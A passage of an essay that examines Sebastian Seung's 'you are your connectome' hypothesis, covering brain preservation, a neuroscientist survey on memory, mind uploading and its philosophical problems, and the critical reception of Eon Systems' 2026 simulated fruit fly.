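The foundation has also tried to answer the objection by defining the connectome more broadly. Its *What is Brain Preservation?* says that the connections alone are not considered enough to hold a person's memories, and it includes molecules at each synapse and in the cell's nucleus in the connectome. It says that this is what Seung means by "I am my connectome". This broader claim is easier to believe, but the prize tested only whether the connections were preserved.

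*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three came from a list of people who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 were named on abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were low, at 12% and 7% respectively, even though the researchers paid people to take part. Two of the researchers have some stake in the subject, since Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation and Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it is unlikely to have attracted many people because of their views on cryonics.

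About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular details, a view close to Seung's. But only 46% agreed that someone with the necessary knowledge could, in principle, read even one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32% disagreed. The snapshot in the question included the state of individual molecules, so missing chemistry alone doesn't explain their doubts. Asked what else might be needed to read a memory, respondents most often chose a recording of changing neural activity.

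Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a finding that shows why the question is hard. Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called spines. On mature neurons from the hippocampus, spines disappear when the neurons are cooled and return in the same places when they are warmed. Patients keep their memories through deep cooling, so if the same thing happens in their brains, something other than the spines must record where the spines belong.

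The researchers then asked respondents about a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, assuming ideal conditions. The median estimate of the probability that it would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. The memory specialists gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, although with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

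The median estimate was 40% that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour, using its preserved structure and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. That was close to the median for decoding a few memories, although emulation should need much more information. The question tests Seung's best defence, that whatever the wiring leaves out is the same in everyone. When the question also allowed detailed recordings from the same animal before it died, the median rose to 62%. Many respondents evidently thought those recordings would supply something about the individual that its preserved structure might not. Nobody has such recordings for any of the people now in storage.

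## Uploading, transhumanism and what Seung will not say

Nobody knows how to undo the chemical bonds in a fixed brain, so anyone who chooses chemical fixation is relying on a computer simulation. Hayworth hopes that someone will slice up his plastic-embedded brain, work out its connectome, and run a simulation that thinks and feels as he does. Seung remarks that this seems even more far-fetched than cryonics, then spends the last chapter of *Connectome*, "Save As . . .", asking whether it could work.

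Seung begins by joking that religions are vague about what lies inside the pearly gates, but that late in the second millennium a new idea emerged: "Heaven is a really powerful computer." The uploaded would be immortal, because someone could restore them from backup copies after a crash. They could improve their bodies by editing the program. They might merge into a "hive mind" with all of humanity's memories, which he compares to union with God.

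He is teasing, but he takes the engineering seriously. He thinks a computer powerful enough to simulate the signals in a human brain could conceivably exist by the end of this century. Connecting it to the world would be comparatively easy. The optic nerve and the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord each contain about a million axons, vastly fewer than the connections inside the brain. Anyone who could simulate those internal connections could also attach cameras and an artificial body, or supply a virtual world.

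### How anyone would know it had worked

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an examiner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Seung adapts the test to the upload of a particular person by using that person's friends and family as the examiners. The upload passes if they can't tell it from the person they knew.

Seung admits that families can be fooled. Martin Guerre disappeared from the French village of Artigat in the sixteenth century. Eight years later a stranger arrived claiming to be him, and Guerre's wife lived with the stranger and had children with him. A court eventually convicted the stranger of imposture, but he was close to winning his appeal when the real Guerre turned up. Seung thinks the impostor might have passed a typed test, since the real Guerre remembered his married life rather poorly. Seung replies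 that differences too subtle for the family to notice may not matter, but the impostor was a different man even though he satisfied the family.

Seung's other check is to ask the upload. People have a model of themselves based on far more data than their friends have. This model would presumably be uploaded with their other memories, so the upload could compare its behaviour with what it expected of itself. Seung sees a problem with this too, because people with brain damage often don't recognise the damage. Amnesiacs may accuse others of deceiving them, and some stroke patients invent reasons why they cannot move a paralysed limb.

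Another problem is that the self-model would come from the same scan as everything else. If the scan lost a childhood memory and every trace of having had it, the upload would not notice the gap. Neither would the family if the person had never told anyone about it. An upload could therefore pass both checks with many of its most private memories missing.

Neither check can show that the upload feels anything. Some philosophers argue that a simulated mind would not be conscious, just as simulated water is not wet. Seung says nobody can refute this, but he points out that the same doubt applies to dogs and other people. He thinks "a sufficiently accurate brain simulation would be conscious."

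Suppose Seung is right and the upload passes both checks. Michael Shermer, who watched the prize-winning rabbit experiment, asked in Scientific American whether being uploaded would be like waking from sleep or unconsciousness. When Anna Bågenholm woke after her accident, the same brain had started working again, but an upload would start in a different object. If a future scanner left the brain unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and both could pass the checks. The one in the original body would be unlikely to agree to die just because the other was doing well.

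The checks measure resemblance, so they cannot settle Shermer's objection. Seung comes closest to the problem in another joke, that a bonus of destroying the brain during the scan is that it removes the question of what to do with your old self. The copy would then have no rival, but it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into the original.

Uploaders have an answer, which Seung explains with a laptop. If he smashed your laptop but the hard drive survived, you could move the files to a new machine and carry on. Uploaders think a person is likewise the pattern of connections between their neurons, which any suitable machine could hold. "Information is the new soul," as Seung puts it, although unlike a soul it can be lost for good, as when a magnet wipes the drive. On this view, both people in the example would be you.

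But the owner of a laptop only wants the files back, while someone about to be scanned also wants to know whether they will survive. The comparison depends on an answer to that question. Seung presents the idea as what uploaders believe and does not say whether he agrees. The worry persists in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, where Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, warns that the process might only copy a person's consciousness while the person dies.

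### What a simulation would have to include

Seung thinks the real difficulty is the practical one of making a simulation accurate enough. The simulation would need a connectome and equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of the connection, and fires if the total passes a threshold. This model works well for many neurons but badly for some. Neurons differ in their ion channels, the molecules responsible for their electrical signals. If every neuron behaved differently, someone would have to measure all of them.

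Seung's solution is to sort neurons into types. Neurons of one type generally behave alike, so researchers could model each type once and reuse the model for every neuron of that type, as engineers do with resistors. He therefore revises his slogan to "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types." Everyone's simulation could share the same models, and only the connectome would be unique to the person.

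This gives him a better answer about the worm than the one he gave at Columbia. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons of about 100 types, so researchers need nearly as many models as neurons, and the models might contain more information than the wiring does. Seung concludes that "You are your connectome" would be a terrible approximation for a worm, though it could be almost perfect for a human, who has far fewer types than neurons. If so, the failure to simulate a worm from its wiring is weak evidence about people. But the argument assumes that neurons of the same type behave alike in all normal brains, and Marder's work on crustaceans gives some reason to doubt that.

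When Seung was writing, nobody had both the wiring of a brain and good models of its neurons. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project in Lausanne had detailed models of many types of cortical neuron, each divided into hundreds of electrical compartments. But it had no cortical connectome, so it connected neurons at random where their branches touched. Researchers studying the worm had its wiring but lacked good models of its neurons. In 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but he did not deliver one. Seung's main complaint was that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success. The family test is useful only once a simulation is close to the real thing, and he wrote that no "Mouse-tin Guerre" was going to fool anyone soon.

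A simulation would also have to change with experience, or the upload could never learn. Seung says models of how connections change are much cruder than models of electrical signals, but he expects them to improve.

He is more worried about signals that bypass the wiring. Neurotransmitter can leak out of a synapse and drift to a neuron that has no connection with the one that released it, and a connectome does not show this. It may be possible to model some of these signals fairly simply. But Seung says that if they turn out to be critical to how the brain works, it might be necessary to reject his hypothesis and simulate the brain atom by atom. He calls that out of the question unless your descendants survive for "galactic time scales". A human brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, about a trillion for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Someone might also have to measure where every atom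 was and how fast it was moving before the simulation could start.

Seung concludes too quickly that a simulation based on the connectome is the uploader's only hope. There are many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and individual atoms. For example, a simulation could track the concentration of a chemical in each tiny region of the brain without following single molecules. Signals outside the synapses would make uploading harder but not necessarily impossible, and a preserved brain might have to retain more than its wiring.

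### Transhumanism as a religion

Seung sees transhumanism as the logical extension of the Enlightenment, with its confidence in human reason. He thinks science also left many people feeling that life had no purpose, and he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. Transhumanists believe that humanity's destiny is to overcome its limits, and anyone can take part by joining Alcor or hoping to upload. In this way, Seung writes, transhumanism "lends meaning to lives that were robbed of it by science."

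In the previous chapter, he compared cryonics to religion to criticize its evidence, but here the comparison is almost a compliment. The two judgements are compatible, since a belief can give people a purpose without being well supported. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral researcher who also appears in the McGovern Institute's article, makes a similar comparison but is much less sympathetic. She calls uploading a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul, and says she is her body as much as her thoughts.

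The epilogue of *Connectome* begins, "It's time to return to reality." Seung writes that we each have one life and one brain, then turns to how neuroscience might help people change their brains. He proposes two "grand challenges": mapping every connection in a mouse brain with electron microscopes, and mapping the connections between regions of a human brain with light microscopes. He estimates that either would take a decade of intense effort. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers now expect the mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years.

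Readers disagreed about how seriously to take the two chapters before the epilogue. In the *Washington Post*, Susan Okie praised Seung's writing but was sceptical of uploading a connectome, which she called a "science-fiction fantasy". The Wilson Quarterly's *Human Circuit Board* called the ends he proposed "logical, if speculative". Kriegeskorte, in Times Higher Education, thought that if Seung was right about the connectome, slicing and simulating a brain might be the only way to save it from death.

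In Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, Gary Stix wrote that Seung's own arguments would have fully justified a "blanket condemnation" of the idea, and he wanted to know why Seung had not made one. The advance copy even contained a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted immortality within a few decades: "I feel quite confident that you, dear readers, will die, and so will I." Stix e-mailed Seung to ask whether these technologies might ever exist.

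Seung declined to say, but told Stix he wasn't being coy. He wrote that nobody can predict events so far ahead, that his guess was no better than anyone else's, and that he didn't want to waste readers' time on matters of opinion. Since he had compared transhumanism to a religion, he thought Stix was really asking whether he belonged to it. He said the answer didn't matter, because transhumanists saw him as working for their cause anyway: "I'm part of their vision of manifest destiny, whether I like it or not."

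Seung was right not to condemn uploading, because his arguments don't show that it is impossible. They show that it would fail if, for example, signals outside the synapses were both essential and too complex to model, but nobody knew whether they were. Seung also tells readers that they will die, which doesn't contradict this, since uploading could arrive too late for them.

The reason he gave is less convincing, because he doesn't keep his opinions out of the book. He says that simulations could be conscious, while admitting that no evidence could settle the matter. He also writes that he is convinced human connectomes will be possible before 2100. He could defend that forecast by pointing to existing machines, whereas nobody knows exactly what an upload would need, but he was evidently willing to guess about the distant future when he wanted to. Kaku, a physicist who writes popular science,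 quotes a line in which Seung leaves the matter open by asking whether we should call the seekers of immortality fools, "Or will they someday chuckle over our graves?"

He was also right that his beliefs make little difference to how useful his work is to transhumanists. A better way to map a mouse brain brings a human map closer, whatever its inventor believes. But Seung had joined the advisory board of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and later judged its prize. Curiosity alone could explain that, but he chose to do it, so "whether I like it or not" doesn't fully describe his role.

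### From wiring diagrams to digital animals

The fly connectome made researchers much better able to test what they could simulate from wiring. Published in October 2024, it contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. The McGovern Institute says it took six years, hundreds of scientists, several AI tools and volunteers around the world who corrected the tracing. Seung Lab has since used the map to discover a circuit that helps flies see shapes.

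Seung then started a company, Memazing, which *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (Vance, 2025) announced on 17 December. The longer extract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation opens at a gathering near Stanford on "synthesizing consciousness through neuroscience", where Seung was the first speaker. Memazing plans to build digital brains in software from maps of animal brains. *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (Core Memory, 2025), from Vance's podcast, suggests that this work could lead to AI that uses less energy or is easier to align with human intelligence, and that it could be a major step toward emulating human brains and "perhaps, one day, making minds uploadable". This is the show's description of the company, so it is weak evidence of what Seung expects.

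Memazing doesn't mean he has changed his mind. In the book he called uploading the ultimate test of "You are your connectome", and a digital mouse would test the idea without anyone promising immortality. But if the company succeeds, he will have built much of what an uploader needs. It is now harder to see him as someone transhumanists claimed as an ally without asking him.

Another company, Eon Systems in San Francisco, made a more dramatic announcement in March 2026. It released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats, while a cloud of dots representing its brain flickers beside it. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

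Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues published in 2024. Its neurons are like the ones in Seung's simplest model, except that their inputs gradually leak away. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and software infers from the images whether it excites or inhibits. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, such as two that control turning and one that controls forward speed. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

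Andregg said the simulated fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain what that measured, and the figure does not appear in the technical account that Eon published two days later. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95% as the accuracy of the earlier model's predictions of motor behaviour, before it had a body. Nobody can tell how closely the simulation resembles a fly without knowing which behaviours Eon counted and what it counted as a match. Seung had made the same complaint about Blue Brain.

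The fly also can't learn, because its connections never change. In Seung's metaphor, the water flows but never reshapes the riverbed. Andregg acknowledges that the fly therefore cannot form long-term memories.

Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sends something like "go forward" to a virtual body that other researchers had already equipped to walk, rather than moving the legs itself. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script telling the virtual fly to groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video.

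Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to translate the worm's output into leg movements. The fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, who once worked in Seung's lab, told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

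The research Eon built on provides better evidence that wiring matters. Before it had a body, Shiu's model could predict which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch, and it identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. A separate model of the fly's visual system matched recordings from real neurons across dozens of experiments, although its builders had to train it on a visual task as well as give it the wiring. These results support Seung's view that a connectome contains a lot of information about how a brain works.

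But all flies feed and groom. Seung's hypothesis is about what makes one individual different from another, especially its memories, and Eon's fly does not test that. A better experiment would be to train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and see whether its simulation also avoids the smell while a simulation of an untrained fly does not. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, takes a similar view in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It says a simulation without the individual's memories is a generic model. It also wants the simulated neurons to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, which goes well beyond Seung's checks on what an upload does and says.

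The missing nerve cord is now less of an obstacle. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in September researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, or about 14 neurons per type, compared with three in the worm, so by Seung's reasoning the wiring should matter more in a fly. But the map doesn't show how experience changes the connections.

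Forecasts still vary widely. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly's brain and a few decades for a human's. Hayworth, who hopes to be uploaded himself, called Eon's video misleading. He thinks a fly will take years to decades, and a human many decades, perhaps centuries.
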